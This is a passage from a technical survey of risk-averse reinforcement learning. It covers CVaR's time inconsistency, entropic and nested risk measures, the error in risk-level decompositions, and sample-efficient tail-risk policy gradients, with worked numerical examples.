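At the start, the bad state accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points in the tail. If the agent plans to take the certain loss, the other 2 points are losses of 5, and the CVaR is 81. If it plans to gamble, 1.38 of those points are losses of 20 and the rest are zero, so the CVaR is 82.76. The agent therefore plans to take the certain loss. But once it has escaped the bad state, the gamble has a CVaR of 3 and the certain loss a CVaR of 5, so it gambles.

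| When the agent compares them | Certain loss | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 81 | 82.76 | Certain loss |
| In the good state | 5 | 3 | Gamble |

The switch happens because the tail covers different outcomes at the two times. At the start, the good state has a 92% probability but makes up only 2 percentage points of the 10% tail, so the agent considers only the worst 2.2% of outcomes in that state. Once it reaches the good state, it considers the worst 10%, which makes it less cautious.

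Such a reversal is a practical problem whether or not it is irrational. If a reviewer caps CVaR at 82 and approves the plan because it scores 81, the agent's actual behavior will score 82.76.

Time consistency rules this out. Acciaio and Penner (2009) survey several versions in *Dynamic risk measures*. In the standard one, if plan X will be no riskier than plan Y in every situation the agent might be in tomorrow, then X is no riskier than Y today. CVaR breaks this rule in the example because the gamble ties with the other plan in the bad state and is better in the good state, yet is worse at the start.

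Write R_t(L) for the risk of the total loss L, given what the agent knows at time t. Time consistency is equivalent to

R_t(L) = R_t(R_{t+1}(L)).

This condition means that we can replace everything that happens after tomorrow with a guaranteed loss equal to its risk, without changing today's risk. CVaR fails this test too. The gamble has a CVaR of 3 in the good state, but replacing it with a guaranteed loss of 3 lowers the initial CVaR from 82.76 to 80.6.

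The problem also appears in the dual representation, where the opponent can make any outcome up to ten times as likely at the start. It raises the bad state from 8% to 80% and the losing gamble from 1.38% to 13.8%. The good state keeps 20%, and the losing gamble makes up 13.8 points of that 20%, so within the good state the gamble now loses with probability 69%. If the opponent instead starts afresh in the good state, it can raise that probability only from 1.5% to 15%. Acciaio and Penner show that a coherent measure is time-consistent only if the opponent's options at the start are exactly the combinations of an allowed change to the next step and an allowed change to everything after it.

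Using CVaR at the start and a different measure later doesn't work either. Suppose the loss in the bad state is 0 instead of 100. The initial CVaR is then 5 for the certain loss and 2.76 for the gamble, so the agent plans to gamble. What can happen in the good state is the same in both versions, so a later measure that considers only what can still happen must rank the two options the same way in both. In one version, that ranking will contradict the plan made at the start. Acciaio and Penner show more generally that, under a mild continuity condition, no time-consistent family of convex risk measures starts with CVaR.

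CVaR even fails a much weaker requirement, that a plan acceptable in every situation tomorrow should be acceptable today. In the previous section's coin toss, the agent's 5% CVaR is 14.5 before the toss but 10 afterward, whichever way the coin lands. With a ceiling of 12, the agent would reject the plan before the toss even though it would be certain to accept it afterward.

### Only the entropic family is left

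The difficulty goes well beyond CVaR. In 2009 Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer published a theorem about risk measures that are monotone and translation-equivariant, assign zero risk to zero loss, and have three further properties:

- relevance, meaning that a loss with some chance of occurring, and no gain to offset it, has positive risk;
- law invariance of the risk assessed at the start;
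- time consistency.

The theorem says that every such measure has the form

R_t(L) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θL), given what is known at time t],

including the limits as θ goes to zero and to infinity. This is the entropic risk measure. Its two limits, the mean and the worst case, are the only coherent members of the family. Negative values of θ are also possible, but they describe an agent that likes risk.

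It is easy to see why the entropic measure passes. In the example, the expectation of exp(θL) at the start is

0.08 exp(100θ) + 0.92 × (its expectation in the good state).

The agent's choice affects only the last factor, so the agent ranks the two actions the same way before and after reaching the good state. It always prefers the gamble if θ is below about 0.26 and the certain loss if θ is larger.

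Showing that nothing else passes is harder. Kupper and Schachermayer's proof used an infinite sequence of periods, but Beiglböck and colleagues prove the result with only two. They start with a loss that depends on a random draw in the second period, independent of the first. Its risk, assessed after the first period, must be the same whatever happened in that period. Suppose it were higher after event A than after an equally likely event B. An agent could face the loss either only after A or only after B. The total loss would have the same distribution in both cases, but the initial risks would differ, which would violate law invariance.

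Each second-period gamble therefore has a fixed risk, and time consistency lets us swap the gamble for a certain loss of that size. Let c(μ) be the risk of a loss with distribution μ. If the first period leads to distribution μ_i with probability p_i, then

c(p_1μ_1 + ... + p_kμ_k) = the risk of losing c(μ_i) with probability p_i.

A classical theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti describes the rules with this substitution property. Apart from the worst case, each one applies an increasing or decreasing function u to the losses, averages the results and then reverses u:

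c = u⁻¹(p_1u(x_1) + ... + p_ku(x_k)).

Translation equivariance requires that adding m to every loss adds exactly m to the risk. This happens only if u(x + m) = a(m)u(x) + b(m) for some numbers a(m) and b(m). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are linear and exponential. A linear u gives the mean, and an exponential u gives the entropic risk measure.

The proof assumes that each period adds new randomness rich enough to produce any distribution, so it does not directly cover a simulator with a few fixed scenarios. The reversal described above can still occur in such a simulator, because it needs only four outcomes.

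### Should it matter when the news arrives?

A designer who wants an objective between the mean and the worst case has to give up coherence or one of the theorem's conditions. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that the theorem's version of law invariance is too strong for problems that unfold over time. Suppose the agent will lose 100 if a coin lands heads. If the coin is tossed today, the agent knows tomorrow whether it has to prepare for the loss, but if the coin is tossed at the end, the agent doesn't find out until then. The total loss has the same distribution in both cases, so the theorem's condition requires both to have the same initial risk.

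They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance. Two plans must have the same risk only if their losses have the same distribution and the agent learns about them in the same way over time. With this condition, relevance and the Fatou property, a measure is time-consistent exactly when the agent can compute it backwards:

R_t(L) = ρ_t(the distribution of R_{t+1}(L), given what is known at time t).

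Each ρ_t is an ordinary law-invariant risk measure, and the designer can choose a different one for each step. The whole measure is coherent if and only if every ρ_t is. When they are, Kusuoka's theorem applies at each step, so ρ_t evaluates the next step's risk as the largest weighted average of its CVaRs over some set of weightings.

Measures built in this way are called nested. A static measure scores the total loss once, whereas a nested measure scores the risk at each step from the risk scores of the next step, working back to the start. Nested CVaR at 10% satisfies all four coherence axioms and is time-consistent. In the reversal example, it assigns 3 to the gamble in the good state and 80.6 to the gamble at the start, compared with 81 for the certain loss, so the agent plans to gamble and later does so.

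Acciaio and Penner interpret nested risk as the smallest reserve fund that can cover the agent's final loss when the owner may add or withdraw money at every step. Before each adjustment, the one-step measure must assign it a risk of at most zero, which makes the adjustment acceptable.

### Nested risk is easy to compute but compounds

Nested measures work with dynamic programming, the standard way of solving an MDP. It starts at the last step and works backwards, storing the best achievable score for every state. With a one-step measure ρ, the rule is

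V_t(s) = the minimum over actions a of ρ(c + V_{t+1}(s')),

where c is the cost of the step and s' is the next state. The only change from the usual method is that ρ replaces the average. The rule works because ρ is monotone, so lowering the risk of a later state can never raise the risk of an earlier one. The agent needs to know its current state, and the time if the horizon is finite, but not how much it has already lost.

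The drawback is that caution compounds across steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten consecutive faults, each with probability 10%, so its true probability is one in ten billion. At the last step, a 10% fault fills the whole worst 5% of outcomes, so nested 5% CVaR has the same value as if the fault were certain. The same is true at every earlier step, so nested CVaR assigns the plan the same risk as a guaranteed catastrophe.

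In Acciaio and Penner's formula for nested CVaR, the opponent may multiply probabilities by up to 1/alpha at every step instead of once. With alpha at 5% and ten steps, the overall limit is 20^10, or about ten trillion, compared with 20 for static CVaR.

The next table compares the two for a catastrophe of severity 1, with alpha at 5%.

| How the catastrophe can happen | True probability | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
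|---|---|---|---|
| One fault with probability 1% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten consecutive faults, 10% each | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000000002 | 1 |
| A 0.01% chance at each of ten steps | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A 1% chance at each of ten steps | 9.6% | 1 | 0.89 |

The two measures differ most when a catastrophe requires several failures. Engineers add backup systems to create exactly this situation, but an agent with a nested objective may assign no value to a tenth backup, or even to a second. When any single step can cause the catastrophe, the measures are close, and nested CVaR can be the less cautious of the two, as in the last row.

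A designer could try to correct for this by using a milder level at each step. For ten steps, a level of 74% per step keeps the opponent's overall factor at 20, because 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The ten faults then score about the same as under static CVaR. But a single fault with probability 1% now scores 0.0135 instead of 0.2, so the agent takes hardly any extra care to avoid disasters that a single fault can cause.

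Nested risk is also hard to explain to anyone who has to approve it. Su and colleagues criticize it because its value depends in complex ways on the sequence in which rewards arrive. Suppose a loss of 100 has a total probability of 1%. If a single event causes the loss, the nested 10% CVaR is 10. If the loss requires two successive faults, each with probability 10%, the nested 10% CVaR is 100. Someone who sees only a record of final losses could not tell these cases apart.

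Su and colleagues also point out that nested CVaR can be unbounded even when every episode is sure to end. Suppose an errand incurs a loss of 1 at each step and has a 90% chance of ending after each one, so it takes about 1.1 steps on average. Nested 5% CVaR treats the 10% chance of continuing as certain at every step, so the risk grows by 1 with each step added to the planning horizon, without limit.

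### Keeping a running total

The alternative is to minimise static CVaR and make the agent follow its original plan. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is the minimum over z of z + (1/alpha) × E[max(0, L − z)], makes this possible. For a fixed z, minimising the expected excess is an ordinary dynamic programming problem, except that the agent must remember how much of the allowance z is left. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott developed this approach for CVaR in 2011. It works as follows:

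1. Add to the state a number y, which starts at z and falls by the cost of each step.
2. At the end of the episode, charge the agent max(0, −y), the amount by which it has overspent.
3. Work backwards to find the lowest expected charge W(s, y) for every state s and every remaining allowance y.
4. Choose the starting z that minimises z + W(s_0, z)/alpha, where s_0 is the first state.

In the reversal example, the best z is 5. In the good state, the certain loss never exceeds this allowance, while the gamble exceeds it by 15 with probability 1.5%, an average excess of 0.225. The agent therefore takes the certain loss, and the total score is 5 + 10 × 0.08 × 95 = 81, as before.

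The agent sticks to its plan because it does not choose z again. If it did so in the good state, it would set z = 0 and take the gamble, for a score of 3. With z fixed, it minimises an expected loss with a kink at z, which is a time-consistent objective. The drawback is that it must remember something about its past that has no effect on its future costs.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations of state and allowance. A problem with 1,000 states, and total losses recorded to the nearest unit up to 10,000, has about ten million. If losses can take any value, the allowance y is continuous and the designer has to approximate it with a grid. Many researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less computation.

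### Why the risk-level shortcut fails

The most popular shortcut keeps track of a risk level instead of a running loss. It rests on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler for splitting CVaR across the states the agent may reach next. If state s has probability p_s,

CVaR_alpha(L) = the maximum over ζ of the sum of ζ_s × CVaR_{y_s}(L, given s), with y_s = alpha × ζ_s/p_s.

Here ζ_s is the probability that the opponent gives to state s, and it may be at most p_s/alpha. Each state's level depends on how much of the tail is left for it. In the reversal example, the opponent gives the good state a probability of 20%, so that state's level is 10% × 0.2/0.92, or about 2.2%. The gamble's CVaR at that level is 13.8, so the formula gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 13.8 = 82.76.

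In 2015 Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They added the risk level to the state and let the agent choose the best action for each combination of state and level. The level lies between 0 and 1, so it is much easier to put on a grid than an unbounded running loss. Many later papers, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles, built on the method under the assumption that it would find the best policy if the grid was fine enough.

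Hau and colleagues proved this false in 2023. Their counterexample, restated in losses, has two equally likely starting states and sets alpha at 50%. In state 1, the agent can play safe, for a loss of 0, or gamble, with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. In state 2, it has no choice and gains 10.

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of outcomes is state 1, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a 20% chance of losing 50 and 30 percentage points of the chance of gaining 10, so the CVaR is (10 − 3)/0.5 = 14. Playing safe is therefore the best policy, and the correct answer is 0.

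The risk-level method gives −4. Let ζ be the probability that the opponent assigns to state 1. With these numbers, ζ is also the risk level in that state. The table shows the expected loss under the opponent's distribution for three values of ζ.

| Opponent's probability for state 1 | Play safe | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

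The true CVaR of a policy is the result when the opponent picks the worst ζ for that policy. This is 0 for playing safe, at ζ = 1, and 14 for gambling, at ζ = 0.4. The agent then chooses the policy with the lower result. The method wrongly reverses this order by letting the agent pick the better action for each ζ before the opponent chooses ζ, so the opponent can get at most −4, at ζ = 0.6.

In effect, the method assumes that the agent can play safe against one version of the opponent and gamble against another, but a real agent has to commit to one action in state 1. The gap of 4 comes from the order of the two choices, so a finer grid cannot close it. The two actions also tie at ζ = 0.6, and if the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, the agent gets a CVaR of 14 when its estimate is −4.

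This error can only lower the reported risk, because it lets the agent choose after the opponent. A designer who uses the method to check a policy's risk against a limit may therefore approve a policy that exceeds the limit.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the method evaluates policies. Suppose the algorithm's policy for state 1 is to play safe at levels up to 0.6 and to gamble at higher levels. The agent arrives with a level of 0.6 and plays safe. The worst half of its outcomes lies entirely in state 1, so evaluating its risk correctly requires a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the policy is to gamble, so no level both produces the agent's action and measures its risk correctly.

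They prove that the reported risk of a policy is right exactly when a consistent set of risk levels exists. The levels must match the opponent's overall change to the probabilities, average out correctly at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it actually takes. The last condition holds automatically if the policy ignores the risk level. Pflug and Pichler's formula is therefore correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and goes wrong only when an algorithm uses it to choose one.

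The method had another attraction, which was that one table of actions seemed to cover every starting level of caution. Godbout and Durand show that this can be impossible. In a version of the problem with three actions, the best one in state 1 depends on the starting level:

| Starting alpha | Best action in state 1 | Level on reaching state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Second | 50% |
| 50% | Third | 50% |
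| 75% | First | 50% |

A policy that sees only the state and the current level would have to take all three actions at once. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each target level. They still find risk levels promising, because the same grid between 0 and 1 suits every task, but they don't resolve how to use risk levels to choose a policy correctly.

They also describe the running-loss method as limited to one starting level, which is true of an agent that trains with a single allowance but not of the full table W(s, y). The designer uses alpha only to pick the starting allowance, so one table, if it is exact, serves every alpha.

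The shortcut works for VaR, even though VaR is not coherent. Hau and colleagues show that the VaR of a plan is the lowest value obtainable by dividing the share alpha among the next states and taking the largest resulting VaR. The division and the agent's choice of action are then both minimisations, so their order does not affect the result. With CVaR, one is a minimisation and the other a maximisation, so changing the order can change the result.

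### Exponentials remove the need for memory

The entropic measure avoids both compounding and the running total. Let W(s) be the lowest achievable expectation of exp(θ × remaining loss) from state s, with W = 1 once the episode has ended. Then

W(s) = the minimum over actions of the sum over s' of p(s') × exp(θc) × W(s'),

where p(s') is the probability of next state s' under that action and c is the cost of getting there. A loss that the agent has already suffered multiplies the score of every action by the same number, so it can't change which action is best.

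Su and colleagues study this measure for total undiscounted loss when episodes end with probability 1 under every policy. They prove that if the best achievable W is finite, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning the agent always takes the same action in the same state. They compute such a policy with close variants of the standard methods, including a linear program. Earlier results required all rewards to have the same sign, but theirs allow both gains and losses.

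W can be infinite if θ is too large. For the errand that costs 1 per step and continues with probability 10%, W is finite only if 0.1 × exp(θ) is below 1, which means θ must be below about 2.3. A risk-averse designer may therefore find that every policy has infinite risk, so the measure can't rank them.

Discounting, which gives later losses less weight, makes the policy more complicated. If each step's cost counts for a fraction γ of the previous one's, the effective θ after t steps is θγ^t. The agent becomes less cautious as time passes and has to keep track of the time. Su and colleagues compare what an optimal policy needs to know under several measures:

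| Measure | With discounting | Without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | State | State |
| Nested CVaR | State | State |
| Entropic | State and time | State |
| EVaR | State and time | State |
| Static CVaR | State and history | State and history |
| VaR | State and history | State and history |

Discounting by 0.9 per step gives the same average loss as a 10% chance that the episode ends after each step, but not the same risk, although designers often treat the two as equivalent. Su and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 0.2 per step. With discounting, it loses exactly 2 in total, so its entropic risk is 2 for every θ. With random endings, the average loss is still 2, but the episode may be long, so the entropic risk is about 3.7 at θ = 0.4 and infinite once θ exceeds about 0.53.

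EVaR inherits most of these advantages because it is the smallest value of Ent_θ(L) + log(1/alpha)/θ over all θ. Su and colleagues solve the entropic problem for a list of values of θ, add the second term to each result and keep the policy with the lowest total. To guarantee an error of at most δ, they space the values so that the second term falls by δ from one to the next. The entropic risk never falls as θ rises, so any θ between two neighbours on the list gives a total at most δ below that of the smaller neighbour. The smallest θ on the list has to be small enough that the entropic risk is within δ of the mean.

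One test case is a gambler who starts with between 1 and 7 units, wins each bet with probability 68% and must stop at 7. The reward is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. With alpha at 20%, the EVaR policy is to quit at once. At 40%, the gambler bets one unit at a time and quits when only one is left, and so never goes broke. At 90%, the gambler makes larger bets and sometimes loses everything. Each policy is a short list giving one bet for each amount of capital, so a person can read and check it.

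Splitting EVaR by risk level, as in the shortcut for CVaR, fails even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues found this error in a method published in 2022. For EVaR, the opponent can change both which state comes next and what happens there, up to a combined limit of log(1/alpha) in relative entropy. The faulty formula fixes how much of that total the opponent can use in each state. Some of it is then assigned to states where the loss is certain and the opponent cannot make it worse, so the formula can understate the risk but never overstates it.

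EVaR is not time-consistent either, and in the reversal example the agent's choice changes in the opposite direction. At the 10% level, the initial EVaR is about 96.8 for the gamble and 96.9 for the certain loss, so the agent plans to gamble. If it recalculates in the good state, the EVaR is 13.9 for the gamble and 5 for the certain loss, so it chooses the certain loss instead. The best θ has risen from about 0.06 to 0.25. To follow its original plan, the agent has to keep the first θ for the whole episode, just as an agent that minimises static CVaR has to keep its first z.

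## How is a policy computed or learned?

Dynamic programming suits an agent that has a model of its environment and few enough states to list. Most robots and software agents have neither, so they learn from episodes in a simulator or in the world. Policy gradient methods can minimise a tail measure using these episodes, but they use only the few that went badly.

### Learning from the worst episodes

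Suppose the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. For one episode, let

g = the sum over its steps of ∇ log π(a_t|s_t).

Let L be the total loss in an episode, and let g be the gradient, with respect to the policy's parameters, of the log-probability of the actions the agent took in that episode. Moving the parameters along g makes those actions more likely. The gradient of the mean loss is E[L × g], so an agent can estimate it by averaging L × g over many episodes, without a model of the environment.

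CVaR needs one more step. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, z is already at its best value, so a slight change in z has no first-order effect. Holding z at VaR gives

∇CVaR_alpha(L) = (1/alpha) × E[max(0, L − VaR_alpha(L)) × g].

Each round of training then works as follows:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Keep the worst alpha × N of them, and take the smallest loss among these as the estimate of VaR.
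3. For each episode kept, multiply g by the amount by which the loss exceeds VaR. Add up the results and divide by alpha × N.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, then run new episodes.

Suppose alpha is 5% and the worst five of 100 episodes lose 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their excesses over the VaR of 50 are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the update most strongly discourages the actions in the episode that lost 90. The other 95 episodes only help to locate VaR.

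With a neural network, this finds a local optimum at best. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that practitioners also tend to use policies that depend only on the current state, although the best policy for static CVaR generally depends on the history too.

### The same idea for any coherent measure

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* extends the method by using the dual representation. The agent runs N episodes and then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the weights q_1, ..., q_N that the opponent would choose for them. The gradient estimate is

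the sum over episodes of q_i × (L_i − m) × g_i,

where m is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the weights add up to 1. There are further terms if the opponent's options themselves change with the policy. The agent can hold the weights fixed while differentiating because the opponent has already chosen the best ones, so a small change in them has no first-order effect. For CVaR, m is VaR and the formula reduces to the one above.

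The opponent can only reweight episodes in the sample. Plan C loses 10,000 with probability 0.01%, so a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster. In that case, the estimated 5% EVaR is 0, although the true value is about 3,980. If the sample contains one disaster, the estimate is about 5,300.

The paper illustrates the method with agents that learn to choose one of three investments. An agent that maximised the mean chose the investment with the highest mean return, 4. An agent that also penalised the semideviation, which counts only results worse than the mean, chose one with a mean of 3 that never returned less than 1 and occasionally returned a great deal. An agent that penalised the standard deviation rejected this investment because of its very large gains. It chose one with a mean of 1, even though the rejected investment was at least as likely to exceed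 any given return. Each update used 10,000 samples, which is a lot for a choice among three options.

Nested risk needs even more simulation. The one-step risk in a state depends on the whole distribution of next states, so the method has to simulate several next states from every state it visits. With 1,000 of these per state, a 100-step episode requires 100,000 extra transitions. In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022) avoid this for nested spectral measures by using scoring functions. A network can learn a mean from single observations by minimising squared error, and it can learn VaR and CVaR together in the same way by minimising a suitable scoring function, so the agent can learn from ordinary episodes. Coache et al. also prove that large enough networks can approximate the nested risk as closely as desired,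 though this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the remaining loss instead of only its mean. For each state, or each state and action, a network typically outputs a list of quantiles. After each step, the agent forms a new estimate by adding the step's cost to a quantile drawn at random from the next state's list. It then raises the quantile at level u by an amount proportional to u if the new estimate is higher, or lowers it by an amount proportional to 1 − u if the new estimate is lower. For the 95% quantile, each increase is 19 times as large as each decrease, so the changes cancel out on average when 5% of new estimates are higher.

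To estimate CVaR, the agent averages the highest quantiles. With 100 quantiles at levels 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%, the 5% CVaR is the average of the top five. For plan A, which loses 100 with probability 1%, the highest is 100 and the other four are 0, so the estimate is 20, which is correct. For plan C, all five are 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true CVaR is also 20. Using 10,000 quantiles could represent plan C's disaster, but the agent would still have to experience it to learn the top value.

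This method updates every quantile at every step, so it uses more of the data than the CVaR gradient does. But an agent that chooses its actions by the CVaR of the remaining loss, recalculated in each state, can abandon its original plan, as the previous section described.

### Why tail objectives waste data

With alpha at 1%, 99 episodes in 100 contribute nothing to the CVaR gradient, so a batch of 400 leaves four to learn from. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) measure the resulting noise by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under their assumptions, relative variance grows in proportion to 1/(alpha × N) for a CVaR constraint and 1/(p × N) for a direct count of violations, where p is the probability of a violation. The direct count therefore becomes a noisier estimate, relative to the true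 value, as the agent learns to avoid violations.

The episodes that the method discards may also include the ones the agent most needs to learn from. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent loses 1 per step, up to 32, and gains 16 if it reaches the target. The short route passes a guard who, in 20% of episodes, deducts an amount that averages 32. This route has a better average return than the long one but a worse 5% CVaR.

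Early in training, many episodes run out of time and end with a loss of exactly 32. If the worst 5% all do so, VaR is also 32, every excess over VaR is zero, and so is the gradient. The agent took the long route in up to half the episodes of a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%, so it never learned to prefer that route.

Greenberg and colleagues also bound the chance of escape. Suppose a share β of outcomes, larger than alpha, ties for the worst loss. The chance that the agent gets past this barrier within n updates of N episodes each is at most

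n × exp(−2N(β − alpha)²).

With β at 25%, α at 5% and 400 episodes per update, the agent's chance of escaping is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower the bound further, because the agent escapes only when a batch contains unusually few of the tied outcomes. Distributional methods showed similar limitations.

### Getting more from each batch

One remedy is to learn from every episode, as in return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025. Restated in terms of losses, the method minimises the average of max(L, z), where z is the VaR of the best CVaR policy. The agent's loss at each step is the increase in max(running loss, z). Episodes that end below z all have the same capped loss, and a standard policy gradient can use them as examples of success. But the designer has to know or estimate z before finding the best policy.

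Luo and Delage keep the CVaR objective but estimate part of its gradient differently. Since CVaR is an average of VaRs, the objective

(1 − ω) × CVaR_alpha(L) + ω × the average of VaR_u(L) for u from 0 to alpha

has the same value for every ω between 0 and 1. The VaR part, however, has a correct step-by-step decomposition, so the agent can learn it from every step of every episode. For each episode, the algorithm draws a level u between 0 and alpha, adjusts it as losses accumulate, and encourages actions that do better than the predicted quantile at that level.

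Luo and Delage compared this combined method with others on three tasks, using only 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method:

- In a maze with alpha at 10%, one square on the short route added random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient learned no reasonable policy. Return capping scored well but did not settle on the safe route in every run, while the combined method did so quickly.
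- In a lunar landing task with alpha at 20%, landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the combined method learned to land on the left nearly every time.
- In a pole-balancing task, also at 20%, the plain CVaR gradient avoided the noisy region but learned slowly. Return capping scored well without consistently avoiding the region, and the combined method did both.

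The gains from small batches are substantial, but the tests don't include rare disasters, because the agent encounters the noise every time it enters the wrong region. Nobody has proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start. As a safeguard, Luo and Delage shrink ω towards zero during training, so that the agent finishes with the ordinary CVaR gradient.

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail at all. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a large loss for any distribution with a given mean and variance. It guarantees P(L > c) ≤ alpha whenever

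mean + standard deviation × √(1/alpha − 1) ≤ c.

At alpha = 2%, the multiplier is exactly 7. The agent can estimate the mean and variance from the whole batch, so the relative variance stays manageable as alpha shrinks if most episodes have some cost. This advantage disappears if nearly all episodes have zero cost, as in plan C.

The table shows results from Tangri and Calliess with a 2% limit, averaged over 30 training runs. Each cell gives the probability of exceeding the cost limit in the second half of training, followed by the reward.

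| Task | Cantelli | CVaR | Direct count | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 0.2%; 81 | 3.8%; 123 | 3.0%; 203 | 69%; 1,321 |
| Navigating around hazards | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 51%; 69 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.6%; 0.67 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 31%; 1.0 |

Only the Cantelli method stayed clearly below 2% on average in every task, but it also earned the lowest reward of the four. In the walking task it was ten times safer than the designer asked for, because Cantelli's inequality has to hold for even the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Assuming a bell curve would remove this caution but cause a much worse error, since in the same task a bell curve with the measured mean and variance understated the probability of a violation by a factor of about two million.

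### Making disasters common in the simulator

Another approach is to change which episodes the agent sees. Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CeSoR, starts training with alpha at 100%, so that the agent learns from every episode, and lowers alpha to its target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a sampler finds the conditions that led to the worst episodes and makes them more frequent.

To correct for this, the algorithm uses importance sampling, which multiplies each episode's contribution by its natural probability divided by its probability under the sampler. If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 80%, episodes with a guard get a weight of 1/4 and those without get a weight of 4. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst share alpha of episodes would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/alpha, which would cancel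 the waste.

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long route. The sampler alone did not remove the blindness, and the gradual change in alpha alone led the agent to the short route. In a driving task with alpha at 1%, the agent had to follow a car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR's CVaR was 28% lower than that of the other agents, while the standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than an agent trained on the mean.

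CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier in a simulator than on a road. To keep training stable, Greenberg and colleagues restricted the weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler made a scenario 100 times as common, its weight should be 1/100 but would be 1/5, so the scenario would count 20 times as much as it should. The restriction is harmless for a guard who appears in a fifth of episodes, but it could badly distort the objective for a one-in-a-million accident.

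Rarer events need a sampler that fits the problem closely. Suppose a loss follows a standard normal distribution and the disaster is a loss above 4.26, which has a probability of about one in 100,000. By Chebyshev's inequality, the designer needs about 200 million ordinary samples to be 95% sure of estimating this probability to within 10%. If the designer instead samples from a normal distribution centred on 4.26, half the samples are disasters, and about 10,000 are enough once they are weighted.

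This works because the designer knows which conditions lead to disasters. While an agent is still learning, those conditions depend on its policy. Suppose a fast delivery robot mostly crashes on wet roads, while a slow one crashes only when its brakes fail. A sampler designed for the fast robot would hardly ever produce a brake failure, and the few it did produce would get very large weights, so the estimate for the slow robot could be worse than one from plain sampling. The designer therefore needs to know the best policy to choose a good sampler, but the sampler is supposed to help find that policy.

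Lam and Meesena call this the "curse of circularity". The usual response is to redesign the sampler after every update, as if the current policy were the best one. Earlier work showed that this is as accurate in the long run as knowing the best sampler from the start. But those results don't establish how many samples training will take, and Lam and Meesena show that the number can still be enormous.

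### Why gradient descent crawls or overshoots

The simplest example in Lam and Meesena finds the VaR of a standard normal loss Z by minimising Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula over a threshold x. The objective's slope is 1 − P(Z > x)/alpha. When alpha is one in 100,000, VaR is about 4.26. Above that value the slope stays between 0 and 1, but below it the objective is much steeper, with a slope of about −50,000 at x = 0.

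Each step of gradient descent moves x against the slope by the slope times a step size. Suppose x starts at 0 and the method uses the exact slope. With a step size of 0.00001, the first step moves x to 0.5, but the steps shrink quickly as the slope flattens, and getting to within 0.1 of VaR takes more than 20,000 steps. With a step size of 0.001, the first step overshoots to 50, where the slope is 1. From there x moves back by only 0.001 per step, so the return takes about 45,000 steps. An even larger step size doesn't help, because it lengthens the first jump in the same proportion as the steps back.

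Lam and Meesena ran gradient descent with importance sampling on this problem, using many starting points and step sizes. They counted a run as successful if it was within 0.1 of VaR after 2,000 steps. Runs that started to the left of VaR failed at every step size unless they started very close to it. Runs that started anywhere to the right reached VaR with high probability when the step size was well chosen.

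They call a starting point on the right a safe start, meaning that its risk term is roughly no larger than at the best solution. For a robot, a safe start might be a policy that drives very slowly. Training then removes unnecessary caution, and the gradients stay moderate throughout.

Even from a safe starting point of x = 10, gradient descent without importance sampling soon became unstable. It needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable as the version with importance sampling, because samples beyond x are extremely rare but each has a weight of 1/alpha. With alpha at one in 100,000, a step size of 0.01 and one sample per step, a single such sample moves x by 1,000.

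The same pattern appeared when they minimised the CVaR of a ten-asset portfolio, again with alpha at one in 100,000. They tried six step sizes with 100 runs each, and counted a run as successful if its CVaR was within 5% of the minimum. With both a safe start and importance sampling, all runs succeeded at one step size and 98% at another. When either was missing, no run succeeded at any step size.

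For convex problems, Lam and Meesena prove that with both ingredients, the number of samples needed grows more slowly than any power of 1/p as the probability of disaster p shrinks. They also construct problems in which leaving out either ingredient makes the number grow like a power of 1/p. Their example without a safe start uses exact gradients, so the failure comes from the shape of the objective, not from noise.

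### How far this carries over to learning agents

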